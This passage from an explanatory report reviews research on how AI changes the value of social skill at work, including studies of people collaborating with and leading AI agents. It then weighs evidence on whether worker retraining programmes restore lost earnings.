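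People working alone got 55.5 per cent of the questions right, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-4o alone and 39 per cent for Llama alone. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

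Riedl and Weidmann then estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and their ability to solve them with AI. The two were only moderately correlated, at 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone. Being good at the questions helped less than half as much with AI as without it. Being good at working with AI helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right, presumably because people with this ability were better at getting the answer out of it and recognising when to trust it.

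The people who gained most from AI tended to write messages that took account of what the AI was likely to know. This habit predicted success with AI but not success when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann connect it to Deming's model, in which social skill makes a partner's abilities easier to use. But they used language models to look for signs of theory of mind in people's messages, and a clear, complete message will get a better answer whether or not its writer was thinking about the AI's point of view. These signs also correlated only modestly (0.22) with the part of collaborative ability unrelated to solo ability.

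*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) reports a more direct test. In it, 249 people each led six teams of humans and six of AI agents through puzzles such as finding the cause of a fault in a machine. Each leader had three followers, and everyone held different clues, so the leader had to question the followers and combine what they knew. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 10 per cent for those one standard deviation below.

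Weidmann and colleagues found that people who led AI agents well usually led people well too, with a correlation of 0.81 after adjusting for noise in the scores. Part of this reflects reasoning ability, but the correlation was still 0.69 when they controlled for intelligence, typing speed and skill at solving similar puzzles alone. With both kinds of team, the better leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers.

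Emotion seemed to matter less with AI. Leaders who expressed more positive feeling did better with human teams but not with AI ones. The ability to read emotions in faces correlated slightly more with success with human teams (0.45) than with AI teams (0.37), though the difference was not statistically significant. Some leaders said that strong human followers were better to work with, because they filtered information and suggested ways to solve the puzzle.

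Together with Ju and Aral's result on friendly messages, this suggests that the skill of working out what a partner knows and asking for it carries over from people to AI, but the skills of building rapport and lifting morale do not, at least in short tasks. The evidence so far comes from puzzles and test questions, and Weidmann and colleagues have not yet checked whether their leadership scores predict success in real jobs.

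### When everyone's application is well written

Employers can reward a skill only if they can detect it, and AI makes that harder. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where workers send a short written proposal and name a price. Before language models, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Most of these jobs were priced between $30 and $250.

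Employers had good reason to value a tailored proposal, because writing one took effort and the workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. According to the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, an application reveals ability if able people find it easier to write well. After language models removed most of the effort, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and the proposals stopped predicting who would complete the job.

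Galdin and Silbert used data from before language models to simulate a market in which employers learn nothing from workers' proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent because workers could compete only on price and on the visible parts of their record, such as ratings. Those visible parts explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

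The effect should be smaller where employers interview candidates or check references. But social skill was already hard to certify, and if a thoughtful letter is no longer a sign of a good communicator, firms will more often find out only after hiring who works well with others. Employers may then rely more on interviews and trial periods, which would favour people who come across well in person, whether or not they are good to work with.

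### Three ways AI could change the return to social skill

Deming's model can show how these results might affect pay. Workers exchange tasks, each exchange wastes part of the work, and social skill reduces the waste. A worker's output compared with working alone is

exp(θs²), where s = ½ × (1 + ln(S*) / θ)

S* is the usable share of exchanged work, and θ measures how much workers' relative strengths differ from task to task. If two equally able workers have social skills of 0.9 and 0.7, and each is paired with a colleague at 0.9, their usable shares are 0.81 and 0.63. When θ is 1, the worker with better social skills earns 8.7 per cent more. The table shows how this advantage changes under different assumptions about AI.

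| What AI does | Pay advantage of the more sociable worker |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7% |
| Raises the usable share by a fifth for both workers | 11.2% |
| Removes half of each worker's losses | 4.5% |
| Becomes a partner that both can use equally well (S* = 0.8) | 0.5% |
| Becomes a partner that takes the same skill to use as a colleague | 8.7% |
| Leaves people more varied work (θ = 2) | 11.0% |
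| Makes workers' strengths more alike (θ = 0.6) | 5.7% |

**AI makes it easier for everyone to coordinate.** It might summarise a meeting, for example, or translate an engineer's note for the sales department. As with email, the return to social skill rises if this helps everyone in proportion, and falls if it mainly helps people who are often misunderstood. A fall seems more likely, because AI gave larger gains to less skilled customer support workers and to people who did worse on test questions when working alone. But those people lacked skill at the task, and no experiment here measured whether AI helps poor communicators more than good ones.

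**AI becomes the partner.** Less sociable workers can now use AI instead of exchanging tasks with colleagues. If AI is equally easy for everyone to use, the return to social skill almost disappears. This case has the most direct support, since people at Procter & Gamble who had AI gained almost nothing from also working with a colleague. However, people differ considerably in how well they work with AI, and the leadership experiment suggests that many of those who do it well are also good with people. The return to social skill would then fall by less, and it would depend more on asking good questions than on being pleasant to work with.

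**AI takes routine tasks and leaves more varied work.** This is Deming's original argument applied to a new technology, and it predicts a rising return to social skill. It fits the findings that pairs at Procter & Gamble were better at choosing ideas and that German managers were reluctant to use AI for complex entry-level work. But in the model, social skill gains value only if workers' strengths differ, and AI can make those strengths more alike. AI erased the difference between proposals from technical and commercial staff, and Ju and Aral found that advertisements made with AI resembled one another more. When two colleagues can each do the other's job with AI, they have less reason to exchange tasks, even if the work is varied.

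On present evidence, the return to social skill among colleagues is more likely to fall than to rise in written office work that AI can share. The model is less informative about work with customers. It also assumes that every worker has something worth trading, so it cannot describe a call centre where AI handles the whole conversation and the job disappears.

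## Does retraining restore the earnings of workers whose skills have lost value?

Retraining can restore lost earnings, but most programmes achieve much less. In randomised trials, the average US job-training programme raised earnings by about $800 a year. A few raised them by up to ten times as much by selecting trainees carefully and preparing them for particular well-paid jobs. Most people in these trials were young or had low incomes, so the results may not apply to an experienced programmer or accountant.

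### What is a course worth if the skill does not last?

Suppose a course raises someone's pay by $5,000 a year at first, and the gain then shrinks as the skill becomes obsolete. Economists count later gains for less than immediate ones, here by 3 per cent a year. The course is then worth

value = 5,000 × (1 − e^(−(λ + 0.03)T)) / (λ + 0.03)

T is the number of working years left, and λ is the rate of loss, which equals ln 2 divided by the half-life.

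| Working years left | Skill never loses value | Half-life of 10 years | Half-life of 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $99,000 | $48,000 | $16,000 |
| 15 | $60,000 | $39,000 | $16,000 |
| 5 | $23,000 | $20,000 | $13,000 |

If a skill loses half its value every 2.5 years, a worker's age hardly affects the total gain from learning it, because nearly all the gain arrives within a decade. The usual argument against training older workers, that they have less time to use what they learn, applies mainly to skills that keep their value for longer.

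A short half-life also makes long courses a poor investment. For a worker with 15 years left to work, a course that costs $30,000, including lost pay, is worth taking if the half-life is ten years but not if it is 2.5 years. With the shorter half-life, a refresher every 2.5 years that restores the full gain is worth about $4,400 before the next one is due, so frequent training is better than one long course if each refresher costs less than that. Job advertisements contain little evidence of a half-life as short as 2.5 years, so this is an extreme case.

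### What general programmes achieve

A gain of $5,000 a year is far above the average. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, by David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff, combines 56 randomised US studies. According to Work Shift, a newsletter on education and work, the programmes took six months on average and cost about $13,000 a person. They raised employment by about 2 percentage points and earnings by about $800 a year. With the same 3 per cent discount, such gains would take about 22 years to cover the cost, even if they never faded.

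The best evidence on the main federal programmes is a national trial described in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018). Between November 2011 and April 2013, the research firm Mathematica and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to three groups. The first group could use every service, including funded training. The second could get individual help from staff but no funded training for the first 15 months. The third had only the basic services open to everyone.

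*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues, 2015) reports that help from staff raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 a person, or 7 to 20 per cent, over the follow-up period. Access to funded training seemed to add nothing within 30 months, but that result is inconclusive because some people without access to the funding found training elsewhere, and the groups' training rates differed little. Mathematica also notes that unemployment was about 8 per cent and that many areas ran out of money for training. Training might have raised earnings more in a stronger economy.

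Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, studied outcomes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which replaced the earlier programmes in 2014. In 23 million records, only about 5 per cent of participants had received training, and most of the rest got lighter help such as job matching. Where the records were complete enough to tell, 45 per cent returned to the same industry and 27 per cent to the same occupation.

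About three-quarters of trainees earned more afterwards, but only 39 per cent moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks. The rise in pay is not a reliable measure of the training's effect, because people often start a course just after their earnings have dropped, and some of that loss would have reversed anyway. The results also leave out people who did not find work, so they probably overstate the gains. Apprentices did best, though this may be partly because employers choose their apprentices. Older participants did worse than younger ones.

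### Why some sectoral programmes work

Sectoral programmes train people for particular jobs that local employers need to fill. They usually screen applicants, teach technical and soft skills, and help participants find a job. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants, most of them Black or Hispanic and without a degree. The table shows the effect of being offered a place.

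| Evaluation | Length of training | Earnings in year 2 | Latest measured earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, four providers | 2 to 32 weeks | +14% | +12% in year 6 |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study, three providers | Mostly under six months | +29% | No later data |
| Year Up | One year, half of it an internship | +39% | +34% in year 5 |
| Project Quest | One to three years | Slightly lower, as most were still studying | +15% in year 11 |

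Most of the earnings gain from WorkAdvance came from better-paid work. In its second and third years, participants worked in only 5 per cent more quarters than the comparison group but earned 13 per cent more.

The occupation people trained for seems to explain much of the difference between providers. Per Scholas, a New York charity, trained people for information technology jobs and raised their earnings by 31 per cent over those two years. St. Nick's Alliance, in the same city, trained people for work such as pest control and had no detectable effect on earnings. Both moved people into the jobs they had trained for, but computer support specialists earned about $49,000 a year and pest controllers about $27,000.

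The gains lasted much longer than a short half-life would suggest. If WorkAdvance's 14 per cent gain had halved every two and a half years, less than 5 per cent would have remained four years later, but 12 per cent did. For Per Scholas, the gain in dollars was even larger five to seven years after people joined, although IT tools change quickly. This is likely because the course got people into jobs where they went on learning. Earnings may depend more on how long the new career lasts than on how quickly the course material dates.

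Other programmes have had difficulty repeating these results. Katz and colleagues describe three later healthcare programmes that produced no detectable gain in earnings within three years. Participants received little more training than the comparison groups, and the jobs they trained for seem to have paid less than those in Project Quest. According to Work Shift, Anthropic's review also found that copies of successful programmes often failed because it can take years to build relationships with employers and learn which skills they need.

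The successful programmes admitted only applicants who passed basic tests and turned up to interviews. The trials randomly assigned applicants after this screening, so the gains are real for the people admitted, but less prepared applicants might gain less. Some trainees may also have taken jobs that other applicants would have got. Katz and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem in occupations with many vacancies, but the trials did not measure how often it happened.

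### Retraining workers exposed to AI

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, compared WIOA trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the estimated gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. The researchers attribute it mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations.

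An earlier version of the study, from August 2025, estimated the average gain at about $1,470 a quarter. Trainees who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040, or 29 per cent less than those who trained for something more general.

A gain of $3,000 a quarter, or $12,000 a year, is larger than the best sectoral programmes achieved in randomised trials. Some of it is probably not an effect of training. Caseworkers decide who gets training, and they may choose people who already have better prospects. In the August 2025 version, Hyman and colleagues had occupation codes for only 22 per cent of training records. They also included only people with earnings in all three quarters before and all three quarters after the programme, so the estimates leave out anyone whose course did not lead to steady work.

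The rise since 2020 could also reflect the state of the economy. Hyman and colleagues found the largest returns when employers were short of workers, and suggest that firms were then more willing to consider people with unfamiliar backgrounds. That would help explain why the national trial, held when unemployment was high, showed no sign of a gain. It also means returns could fall if AI put many people out of work at once.

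Programmes set up in response to AI are too new to have shown results. RAISE US, an organisation that aims to help workers through the transition, has raised more than $500 million, according to Work Shift. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), a US Senate bill to forecast AI's effects on jobs and collect better data for training programmes, had not become law by February 2026.

### A degree after an injury

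Much longer retraining can restore earnings when the alternative is leaving work altogether. Humlum, Munch and Plato (2025), in *Changing Tracks*, studied Danes who could no longer do physical jobs after an accident at work. Those who retrained because they had access to higher education moved into full-time work and earned 25 per cent more than before the injury, whereas without that access they would have ended up on disability benefits.

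People who choose to study may differ from those who don't, so the researchers compared injured Danish workers whose vocational qualifications gave them different access to higher education. A carpenter can go straight into a bachelor's programme in construction architecture, but a landscape gardener has to finish high school first. Workers with and without direct access had similar earnings before their accidents and similar injuries. Among those too old to consider studying, the two groups also fared alike afterwards, so access to education probably explains the difference among the young.

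In the 2023 version of the study, Humlum and colleagues report that only about 13 per cent of injured workers enrolled in any degree within ten years. About half of those aged 20 to 25 went into higher education, compared with 6 per cent of those aged 40 to 50 and none over 50. The researchers estimate that subsidies would pay for themselves for about a third of the middle-aged group. Money may not be the main obstacle, since tuition was already free. In another Danish study, *When Offshoring Threatens Jobs*, the value of a course also had little effect on manufacturing workers' decisions to retrain.

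Humlum and Plato (2025), in *Reskilling and Resilience*, found that retraining also reduced depression among injured workers and their partners. Counting better mental health and the benefits to partners adds 83 per cent to the value of the earnings gain.

These results do not readily apply to people displaced by AI. The injured workers had lost physical ability and could move into office work, but a displaced office worker may find that AI is also changing the jobs a degree leads to. The injured workers also gave up little by studying, because many would otherwise have had no job. The case for a long course is much weaker for someone who could soon find another job at slightly lower pay.

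### General or vocational education?

If skills become obsolete, students might do better with a general education, which prepares them to learn different jobs later. Eric Hanushek and colleagues reported in 2017 that vocational education makes it easier to start work but is associated with lower employment later in life. They attributed the lower employment to technological change, which general education seems to help people adapt to.

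Their comparison has the same weakness as Deming and Noray's comparison of graduates by age, because the older people trained decades before the younger ones. People who choose vocational education also differ from those who do not, and those differences may matter more as people age. Vocational qualifications often lead to physical work, so some of the fall in employment may be due to injuries rather than obsolete skills, as the Danish study suggests.

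A Finnish study by Mikko Silliman and Hanna Virtanen avoids much of the selection problem by comparing applicants just above and just below the admission threshold for vocational schools. Those admitted earned more in their early thirties, and their advantage showed no sign of fading. Results at that age can't rule out a disadvantage at 50, but they are evidence against steering every student away from vocational courses.

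The Danish carpenters had learned a trade through a vocational course and could still go on to a degree when they needed one, which the gardeners could not easily do. For a student, whether a course leads to further study may matter as much as whether it is general or vocational.

The gains from retraining also depend on how widely employers recognise the skill. Katz and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Uganda in which vocational training that led to a certificate produced more lasting gains than training of the same length inside a single firm.

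### Who pays?

Employers have little reason to fund skills that workers can take elsewhere. Suppose a course costs $5,000 and raises a worker's output by $2,000 a year for ten years. The worker gets half of this as higher pay, and a quarter of trained workers leave each year. The employer can expect to recover only about $3,800. It will therefore not pay for the course, even though the course produces $20,000 of extra output in total.

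The worker would gain by paying for a course, but may not have $5,000 or know which one is worth it. Katz and colleagues argue that sectoral programmes raise earnings so much partly because they provide useful training that employers don't offer for fear of losing the people they train.

Employers have more reason to pay for training when competitors cannot tell which workers have the skill. The Indian garment manufacturer that taught its workers soft skills kept most of the gain, partly because other firms did not know who had improved. Employers can also have more reason to pay when a skill loses value quickly, because a larger share of its value comes before the worker leaves. If the extra output in the example fell by 24 per cent a year, the employer's share of the total would rise from 19 to about 30 per cent. Firms are therefore more likely to pay for a short course on their current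 software than for a degree.

Workers and governments therefore bear much of the cost of longer retraining. The United States spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers for around 200,000 people, according to figures Jacobs and Canedy take from Deming. That is about $2,500 each, compared with the average cost of $13,000 in the trials that Anthropic reviewed. Recipients must also choose from more than 75,000 programmes without comparable data on results.

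Governments can also support income directly. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lose jobs to imports or offshoring, combines training with income support and help with moving. Jacobs and Canedy cite evidence that its wage insurance, which covers part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one, may help people return to work sooner and earn more over time. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recommends combining compensation with retraining for workers displaced by AI.

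### A programmer, an office worker and a student

For a mid-career technical worker, the best-supported option is to learn related tools while working. Many Flash programmers did this, and much of what they already knew remained useful. A full-time course is much riskier. Someone earning $106,000, roughly the average for computer science and engineering graduates at 40, would give up more than $200,000 in pay during a two-year course. If they had 20 working years left at the start, even a free course would have to raise their later pay by about $16,000 a year to make up for that.

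None of the trials covered here tested retraining for experienced technical staff. According to Anthropic's review, skilled professionals may need years of retraining to recover their previous incomes. However, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million US workers most exposed to AI are in occupations where people have an above-average capacity to manage a job change.

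Displaced office workers more closely resemble the people Hyman and colleagues studied. The most common AI-exposed occupations among those trainees included customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Individual help with finding work is a sensible first step, because it is cheap and raised earnings in the national trial. If that fails, the evidence favours training for a specific, better-paid occupation that is less exposed to AI, through a programme with links to employers.

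The first thing to check about retraining is the pay in the new occupation. According to Deming's figures, about 40 per cent of participants in federal programmes go into low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant. These jobs may be safe from AI but still pay workers less than they earned before. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2026) finds that workers who were already vulnerable lose the most earnings after losing a job. Public money would therefore do the most good if it went to them first.

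Students have the most to gain from lasting skills because they have decades to use them. This is a reason to learn mathematics, writing or statistics alongside particular tools, but not to avoid technical degrees, whose graduates still earned more than most others at 50. Apprenticeships are another reasonable choice, particularly where they lead to a qualification that other employers recognise. France more than doubled participation in five years, to about a million, with a large subsidy for each apprentice. The policy researcher Rachel Lipson warns, according to Work Shift, that such subsidies can pay for training that firms would have provided anyway, and that job-specific skills can still become obsolete.
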